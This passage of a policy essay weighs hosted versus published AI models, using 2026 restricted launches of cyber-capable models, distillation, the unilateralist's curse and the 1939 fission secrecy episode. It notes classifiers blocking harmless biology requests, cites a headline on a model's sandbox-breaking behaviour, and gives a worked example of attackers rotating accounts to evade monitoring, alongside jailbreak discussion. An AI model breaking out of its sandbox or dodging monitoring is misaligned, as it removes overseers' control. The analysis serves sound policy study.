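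Admitted users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data in all three tiers. A security firm also needs separate approval before it uses the models on behalf of clients. Under one arrangement, clients can't send requests to the model and receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. They get some of the benefit without direct access, a restriction nobody could enforce if the model were a published file.

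The provider can also monitor what users do, which works best against attacks that take many steps. Suppose the provider has a 5% chance of noticing each harmful request and closing the account. An attacker who needs only one answer gets it 95% of the time, but one who needs 50 succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the second attacker can open ten accounts and start again each time, his chance of at least one success rises to about 55%, possibly more because he can carry unfinished work from one account to the next. Checking identities therefore makes monitoring more effective, because it makes opening several accounts harder.

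Finally, the provider can withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to do so at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A provider can also withdraw a capability from everybody if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Hosted access is therefore largely reversible, although the provider can't take back answers that users have already received.

### What still escapes

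All of these controls depend on the provider having the only copy. Someone who steals the weights can run them without an identity check, a monitor or any risk of losing access.

Distillation is slower, because a competitor must first collect many of the hosted model's answers. Anthropic says this collection happens on an industrial scale and that its newer defences cut the amount of data imitators collected by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Suppose an imitator needs a million answers and could once collect 10,000 a day. A 90% cut lengthens the job from 100 days to almost three years, and a 99% cut to 27 years, provided the imitator can't open more accounts. Anthropic's own percentages don't show how good a model the remaining data would produce.

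An output may also be hazardous in itself. A working program for breaking into a computer is as easy to copy as any other file, so once one user has it, the provider cannot control who uses it next. Providers therefore try to stop such outputs from reaching anyone unapproved, and other people try to get round those safeguards. When Anthropic launched a new public model in June 2026, it reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards generally. But the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

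### The restricted launches of 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It instead gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

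A week later Anthropic changed its approach and offered one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the approved defenders. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation. When they detect any of these, an older, weaker model answers instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic did the same on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of a single model, and again in November with version 5.2.

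Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same price, as did both versions of 5.2. The exclusion comes entirely from the identity checks and classifiers, not from charging more for the dangerous version.

OpenAI adopted a similar division for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version, which OpenAI began to roll out two days later, refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. A small group of unnamed "alpha testers" got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to then widen defensive use through its Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused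 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch some of the rest.

### What the selected defenders achieved

A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the defenders, about 50 partners in total, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

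Repairs came more slowly. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The count of patches was early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it misses some unannounced repairs. Even so, Anthropic concluded that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them.

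People also had to check what the model found. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

Later figures are larger but harder to interpret. Some participants reported a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed, so the total can't be used to judge how much safer anyone is. The security company VulnCheck also could not reconcile the entries in Anthropic's public ledger with its claim that software maintainers had fixed 421 of the findings.

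The security writer Bruce Schneier is more dismissive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details. His objection is fair, but his denial is harder to accept because Mozilla's count and AISI's simulated attacks both suggest that Mythos is better. However, Mozilla was working closely with Anthropic and may have searched harder the second time.

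### What exclusion costs

Arrow's worry about underuse applies to anyone the provider turns away or slows down. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average could stay low even if one profession were almost entirely excluded. If biologists account for one session in 50 and the safeguards trigger in every one of those sessions, the average rises by only two percentage points. Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from researchers.

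An answer from a weaker model is still better than a refusal. If a biologist would gain $100 from Fable's answer and $70 from the older model's, rerouting her request costs her $30. A screen therefore blocks less benefit when the people it catches have a good alternative.

Better classifiers can reduce the loss further. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If both statements are right, more than half of the blocks with Fable 5.1 did not improve safety.

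The price of access has fallen too. Once participants had used up their credits, Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, and Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40, a total fall of 68% in seven months. Some of the fall may reflect lower running costs, but developers don't publish those costs, so outsiders can't measure the markup. A company that has to recover the expense of training can't charge running costs alone. OpenAI also regards selling its models for defence against cyberattacks as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026). A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be priced out, even though other people would benefit from the repairs. Anthropic has tried to offset this with free credits, including a $35 million fund for open-source developers (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to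 Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026).

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. From June, Anthropic kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days and promised not to train new models on it. A defender's traffic may include details of unrepaired flaws, which would make the provider's records worth stealing. Anthropic has since begun testing a system that monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In the meantime, the company lets some eligible customers avoid retention altogether.

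The remaining drawback is that a few companies decide who may use a powerful tool. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Users can also lose access through no fault of their own. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody, apologising in its notice but giving no reason. The technology site tbreak says that the suspension followed a US government order and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Defenders who relied on the suspended models had to do without them, whereas nobody could have taken away a published copy. Governments also influence who gets access. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic now reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government.

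Shevlane anticipated the complaint about private power. He suggested that governments could set the rules for access, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, or that an independent body could decide. He also doubted that publishing a model would spread power more evenly, because publication lets each person use the model but gives them no say in how others use it. The powerful may also gain most from a tool that everyone can have. Handcuffs on general sale, for example, are more useful to the police, who can make arrests, than to the public, who mostly can't. This is a good reply to people who call open release democratic, but a weaker one to a biologist whose request the provider has refused, since she only wanted to use the model herself.

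### Nonproliferation or resilience

Hosted access excludes people from a model only if its developer chooses to host it rather than publish its weights. People disagree about whether governments should stop other developers from publishing dangerous weights.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposes releasing the weights of models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. It proposes a nonproliferation policy modelled on how states keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Governments would track advanced AI chips, developers would secure their weights, and hosted models would have safeguards against misuse. The policy is aimed at rogue actors, while deterrence would be used against rival great powers. It could therefore still work if China turned out to have an equally capable model, as long as China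 didn't publish it either. The case is strongest for biology, where one successful attack might kill millions and defenders can't send out a patch as they can for software. Keeping the capability from most would-be attackers for a few years could be very valuable even if the policy eventually failed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it would last even that long. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so nonproliferation would require extraordinary international cooperation. They also thought nonproliferation would make society more fragile, because if everyone depends on a few guarded models, a failure in one affects everyone. They preferred resilience, meaning measures that make attacks less likely to succeed and less damaging when they do. Most of these measures work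 outside the model, such as email filters that block fraudulent messages.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), policy researcher Helen Toner argues that as the computing power needed for a given capability falls, a government that wants to contain it must control more and more ordinary computers, and its methods will become more intrusive. Toner would accept that the capability is going to spread and use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a leading developer first reaches a capability and when it becomes widely available.

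Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly others can reproduce a dangerous capability and whether controls on chips and weights would slow them much. For computer attacks, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, which supports the position of Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner. The lag is weaker evidence about biology. AISI also measured it while developers were free to publish, so it can't show what a ban enforced by the major powers would achieve.

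They also differ on how fast defenders can adapt. Only 75 of 530 reported flaws had been patched by late May, so a buffer of a few months looks short, even for software. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could take this as a reason to lengthen the buffer by force. Toner could reply that the money spent on enforcement would do more good if it were spent on writing and installing patches. Relying on resilience also means assuming that society can absorb the attacks that get through, which is plausible for fraud but much less so for an engineered pandemic.

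It is also unclear whether governments could confine the controls to a handful of very dangerous models. Photo ID checks and government reviews currently apply to people who want unusually powerful security tools. If models with the same capabilities can soon run on an office computer, containing them would mean supervising far more people, and the policy could cost more than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect.

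Both sides can support a launch like that of Mythos Preview, which kept a dangerous capability from the public and gave defenders time to prepare. Anthropic predicted that many other companies would soon have equally capable models. The two sides disagree about what follows if time runs out before the defences are ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would still forbid anyone to publish a model that could help make a weapon of mass destruction, while Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner would expect somebody to publish one anyway.

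## Who produces and who releases hazardous knowledge

Whether somebody publishes a dangerous model depends partly on what developers gain by building and sharing one, and on how much of the harm they bear. Arrow argued that private firms do too little research because an inventor collects only part of what an invention is worth to society. By the same reasoning, a developer who bears only part of the harm may do too much dangerous research and release too much of what it finds.

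### Private and social payoffs

Let B be the total benefit of a research project, H the total harm and C the cost of the research. The developer captures a share α of the benefit and bears a share β of the harm, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Then

social payoff = B − H − C

private payoff = αB − βH − C.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

private payoff − social payoff = (1 − β)H − (1 − α)B.

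The developer is therefore too keen on research that harms outsiders more than it benefits them, and too reluctant when the benefit to outsiders is larger than the harm. The table shows three hypothetical projects, in millions of dollars, for a developer who captures 40% of the benefit and bears 20% of the harm.

| Project | Benefit | Harm | Cost | Private payoff | Social payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
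| No misuse | 100 | 0 | 50 | −10 | 50 |
| Some misuse | 100 | 75 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| More misuse | 100 | 125 | 10 | 5 | −35 |

The project with no misuse is Arrow's case, in which the developer abandons research that society would want. In the project with some misuse, outsiders gain $60 million and lose $60 million, so these effects cancel out and the developer makes the right choice. With more misuse, outsiders still gain $60 million but lose $100 million, and the developer goes ahead with research that does more harm than good.

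As with the polluting monopolist, correcting only one of the two errors can make things worse. If a court made the developer pay for all the harm from the middle project, the developer's private payoff would fall to −$45 million and it would abandon research worth $15 million to society. A subsidy that covered the uncaptured benefit would instead strengthen the incentive to pursue the most harmful project, raising its private payoff from $5 million to $65 million.

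Even if a developer's errors cancel when it decides whether to do the research, they may not cancel when it decides how to release the results. Suppose a screen would cut the harm of the middle project from $75 million to $15 million and the benefit from $100 million to $90 million. Society would gain $50 million, but the developer would gain only $8 million, because it would avoid $12 million of harm and lose $4 million of revenue. If the screen cost $20 million, the developer would release the method freely, even though screening would leave society $30 million better off.

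### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who care about everybody's losses can still misjudge them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when many well-meaning people can each take some action alone, the action happens more often than it should.

Suppose that n companies hold the same dangerous method and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release to be beneficial, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one releases it follows the same formula as the chance that at least one attacker succeeds:

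1 − 0.9^n.

The chance that at least one company releases is 10% with one company, 41% with five, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. If one of ten companies resolves never to release and the other nine carry on as before, the chance falls only from 65% to 61%.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the chance of a wrong judgement depends on the size of the harm. Each actor estimates the value of release with some random error, and releases if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each actor has about a 16% chance of releasing, and four actors have about a 50% chance of at least one release. Among harmful releases, mildly harmful ones are the most likely to happen because they are the easiest to mistake for good ones.

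Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Bidders may estimate an item's value correctly on average, but the winner is the one with the highest estimate and so tends to overpay. Likewise, the most optimistic holder decides whether a secret gets out. This can happen even if the holders are unselfish and, as a group, not biased towards optimism. Where developers also escape most of the harm, as in the table, the two problems compound each other.

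### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to remove the excess of harmful actions. The simplest way to follow it is to share and discuss evidence. But the holders of a dangerous method may not know who else has it, they may still disagree after the discussion, and sharing the evidence may spread the hazard.

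Holders who cannot consult one another can instead allow for the curse in their own estimates. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than his estimate because he will win only if everyone else's estimate is lower. Similarly, a company should ask what release would be worth if every other holder opposed it. In one of the paper's calculations, the true value of releasing and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. A single holder should release if its estimate is above zero, but each of two holders should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four at least 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often reason this way in practice.

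They also suggest that holders follow a group's decision even if they still disagree with it. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the risk with ten holders from 65% to 10%. Under a majority vote, if each of the ten has an independent 10% chance of error, at least six wrongly favour release in only about 0.015% of cases. If they judge beneficial releases equally well, they approve 99.8% of those. Holders who can't organise a vote can try to imagine how one would turn out.

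Scientists have sometimes decided together whether to pursue potentially hazardous research. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

It is less clear who should vote. A vote among those able to release a method leaves out both the people who thought it too dangerous to develop and anyone an attack might harm. But an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) points out that outsiders can't judge a secret properly without learning it, and telling them would amount to releasing it.

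### Correlated judgements, vetoes and history

The 65% figure assumes that the companies' errors are independent. If every company relies on the same flawed safety test, they will all reach the same conclusion, and the chance of a release will be 10% however many companies there are. If ten companies rely on the same test half of the time and judge independently otherwise, the chance is about 38%.

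Correlated errors make the curse milder, but they also make voting less useful. If all ten companies make the same errors, a majority vote will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single company. How independently people reached their views therefore matters more than how many of them agree. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. An action the guru dislikes looks unilateral, even if the remaining 10% follow many different teachers and all support it.

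The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something good. If ten governments must all approve a beneficial release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as a possible example. Requiring unanimous consent would prevent nearly all harmful releases but also most beneficial ones, which is a good reason to prefer a majority vote.

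Bostrom and colleagues concede that following the principle of conformity might not have made history go better. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them presumably opposed a leak. The forum post adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis as people who did good by defying those around them, and argues that society already punishes dissent enough. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember. They also suggest that the curse may have usefully offset excessive deference to authority, which is now weaker in science.

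Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials are designed to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Hazardous knowledge often involves all three, and later checks cannot undo its release.

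The forum post acknowledges that sharing weapons technology requires particular caution, but describes altruists who act alone as a minor factor in such sharing. In 1939, however, a few physicists who did not want to arm anyone had to decide whether to publish results that could lead to an atomic bomb.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms can split when a neutron strikes them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing the details.

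On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, and said he would send a cable if physicists agreed on secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had found the same. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication if the majority wanted to, much as Bostrom and colleagues later recommended.

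Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it, and another American group promised to cooperate.

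Joliot refused. According to the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, he apparently did so because a letter on the subject had already appeared in print. Weart found other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everybody would keep to an agreement promoted by two refugees, and expected copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway. He also feared losing credit for his discoveries and, with it, funding for research on nuclear power. He thought a bomb was a long way off, which was correct for the only design physicists had then considered, one using tons of natural uranium.

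Joliot's refusal shows how one holder can defeat an agreement that nearly everyone else supports. He refused partly because he misjudged the danger, but also because he had private reasons to publish and little trust in the others. A rule of deferring to the majority would have addressed the misjudgement, but he would still have needed some assurance about his credit, his funding and other people's restraint.

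In April his group published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published too. The French estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Weart says that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously", but the harm is hard to measure, because publication also alerted Germany's enemies and Germany never built a bomb.

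Secrecy worked better in 1940. That June, two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium without noticing its relevance to fission, and colleagues protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks Breit had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, without any government involvement.

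Breit succeeded partly because he needed only a few editors to cooperate, not every physicist. His promise about dates also protected the authors' credit. Szilard had suggested going further by paying young physicists who held back their work, since they gave up the most by not publishing. By the time Breit acted, German troops were also defeating France, and scientists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier accepted it.

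The physicists could no longer conceal the idea of a chain reaction, but they could still withhold details. That spring, Fermi had reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, abandoned it and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have mattered much, because the project was far behind for other reasons.

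### Whether to create the capability at all

Breit's committee was protecting results that physicists already had. A society that forgoes a dangerous technology has less to keep secret, but it also gives up the benefits. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) examines this trade-off for AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. In the model, a single planner decides on everybody's behalf how much to use the AI. The model does not cover sharing the technology.

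The numerical results here come from the working-paper version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Each year of use raises consumption by g, which he sets at 10%, and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

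δ × v ≤ g.

If δ is 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 10. The value v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra consumption. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| Risk aversion γ | Years of use | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
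| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, the planner should never use the AI at any of these levels of risk aversion, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. With γ at 1, doubling the yearly risk changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none. Jones says he made up both values of δ for illustration, so the table shows how sensitive the answer is and does not recommend a particular length of time.

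In a richer version of the model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. The next table gives the highest risk worth accepting when the alternative is 2% annual growth without AI.

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

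When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because it can make people only so much better off. Longer lives justify much more risk. Cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people who would otherwise die of disease may reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI instead. This reasoning treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

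The planner in the simpler model can stop after 4.5 years, but a developer who has published an AI model can't make anyone else stop. If most people have a risk aversion (γ) of 2 and one holder of the AI model has a γ of 1, that holder will want to continue for 40 years. Jones (2025) wonders in his slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, whether entrepreneurs are less risk averse than other people. If they are, release could leave the decision about when to stop to the people most willing to take risks, even if nobody has misjudged the risk.

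### Changing the order of discovery

A society can try to change the order in which discoveries arrive rather than stop research altogether. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

Suppose a dangerous method will arrive in five years and a defence against it in eight, and attackers will do $100 million of harm in each of the three years between. Bringing the defence forward by two years would prevent $200 million of harm, as would delaying the method by two years. But if the method also has legitimate uses worth $40 million a year, delaying it would lose $80 million of benefit that an earlier defence would preserve.

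Speeding up a defence also requires less cooperation than a halt, which fails if a single laboratory carries on. Private firms will probably invest too little in defences, for the reason Arrow gave, which is a case for government subsidies. Jones notes that AI laboratories don't account for the risks they impose on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax the processors used for AI and spend the revenue on safety.

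Jones estimates that such spending could be large. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth up to $100,000 per person. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of US economic output a year. How much a government should actually spend depends on how far the money reduces the risk. Even when he assumes that the risk is low and the spending is not very effective, Jones gets just under 2% of output.

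The approach requires telling protective research from dangerous research in advance. This is hard when the same work can both protect and harm, as with the H5N1 papers or AI models that find software flaws. The approach also helps little against dangers for which nobody can develop a defence. In those cases a society may still have to choose between delaying the research and accepting the risk.

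### What rivals know about each other

A developer who wants to wait for better defences may fear that a rival won't. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, ask whether such a race becomes safer when competitors know how capable their rivals are. Knowing a rival's capabilities is different from knowing how to build the technology, but the two kinds of knowledge often spread together. A company that announces its model's test scores shows rivals how close they are to matching it, even if it keeps the weights private.

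In their model, two states race to develop a powerful technology. Each has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance k is x − s. State i beats state j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

The winner uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50.

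In the extreme case, the state with the better performance always wins and both capabilities are public. The leader's safety then equals its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, where η measures how bad it is to lose to the rival. If η is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 can maintain complete safety. With a lead of 0.45 the chance of disaster is 50%, and with a lead of 0.09 it is 90%. Public knowledge therefore makes a race safer when the lead is large and more dangerous when it is small.

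Which effect matters more depends on m, which sets how decisive a small lead is. When a small lead is very decisive and the states are bitter rivals, public knowledge can increase the overall risk, because states that find themselves nearly level cut safety drastically. When a small lead isn't very decisive, states gain little by cutting safety, and public knowledge reduces the risk. In the paper's main illustration, the switch happens when m is about 6. An earlier model that Armstrong co-wrote assumed that the better performer always wins, and found that public knowledge was more dangerous between bitter rivals.

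Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, like the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then has less control over the total risk and less reason to be careful. If both states contribute equally to safety, η is 0.9 and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster (unless it would have chosen the maximum). Like the developer who bears 20% of the harm, each state neglects the benefits of its caution to others.

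Their historical examples illustrate both effects of public knowledge. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have slowed the race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in 1957, the Americans, who were close behind, sped up their programme. These examples are suggestive, but they don't test the model, because nobody can measure m for a real race.

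Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that physicists published openly on fission while the path to a bomb was still unclear, and became secretive once success looked more likely. This fits the wartime censorship better than Joliot's decision. Joliot was competing for scientific credit, where even a small lead is decisive because the first to publish gets most of the recognition. Two days after Szilard's letter about secrecy, Fermi wrote to tell Joliot that Columbia was working on fission too. Weart thinks this gave the French every reason to expect that Fermi would publish first if they waited.
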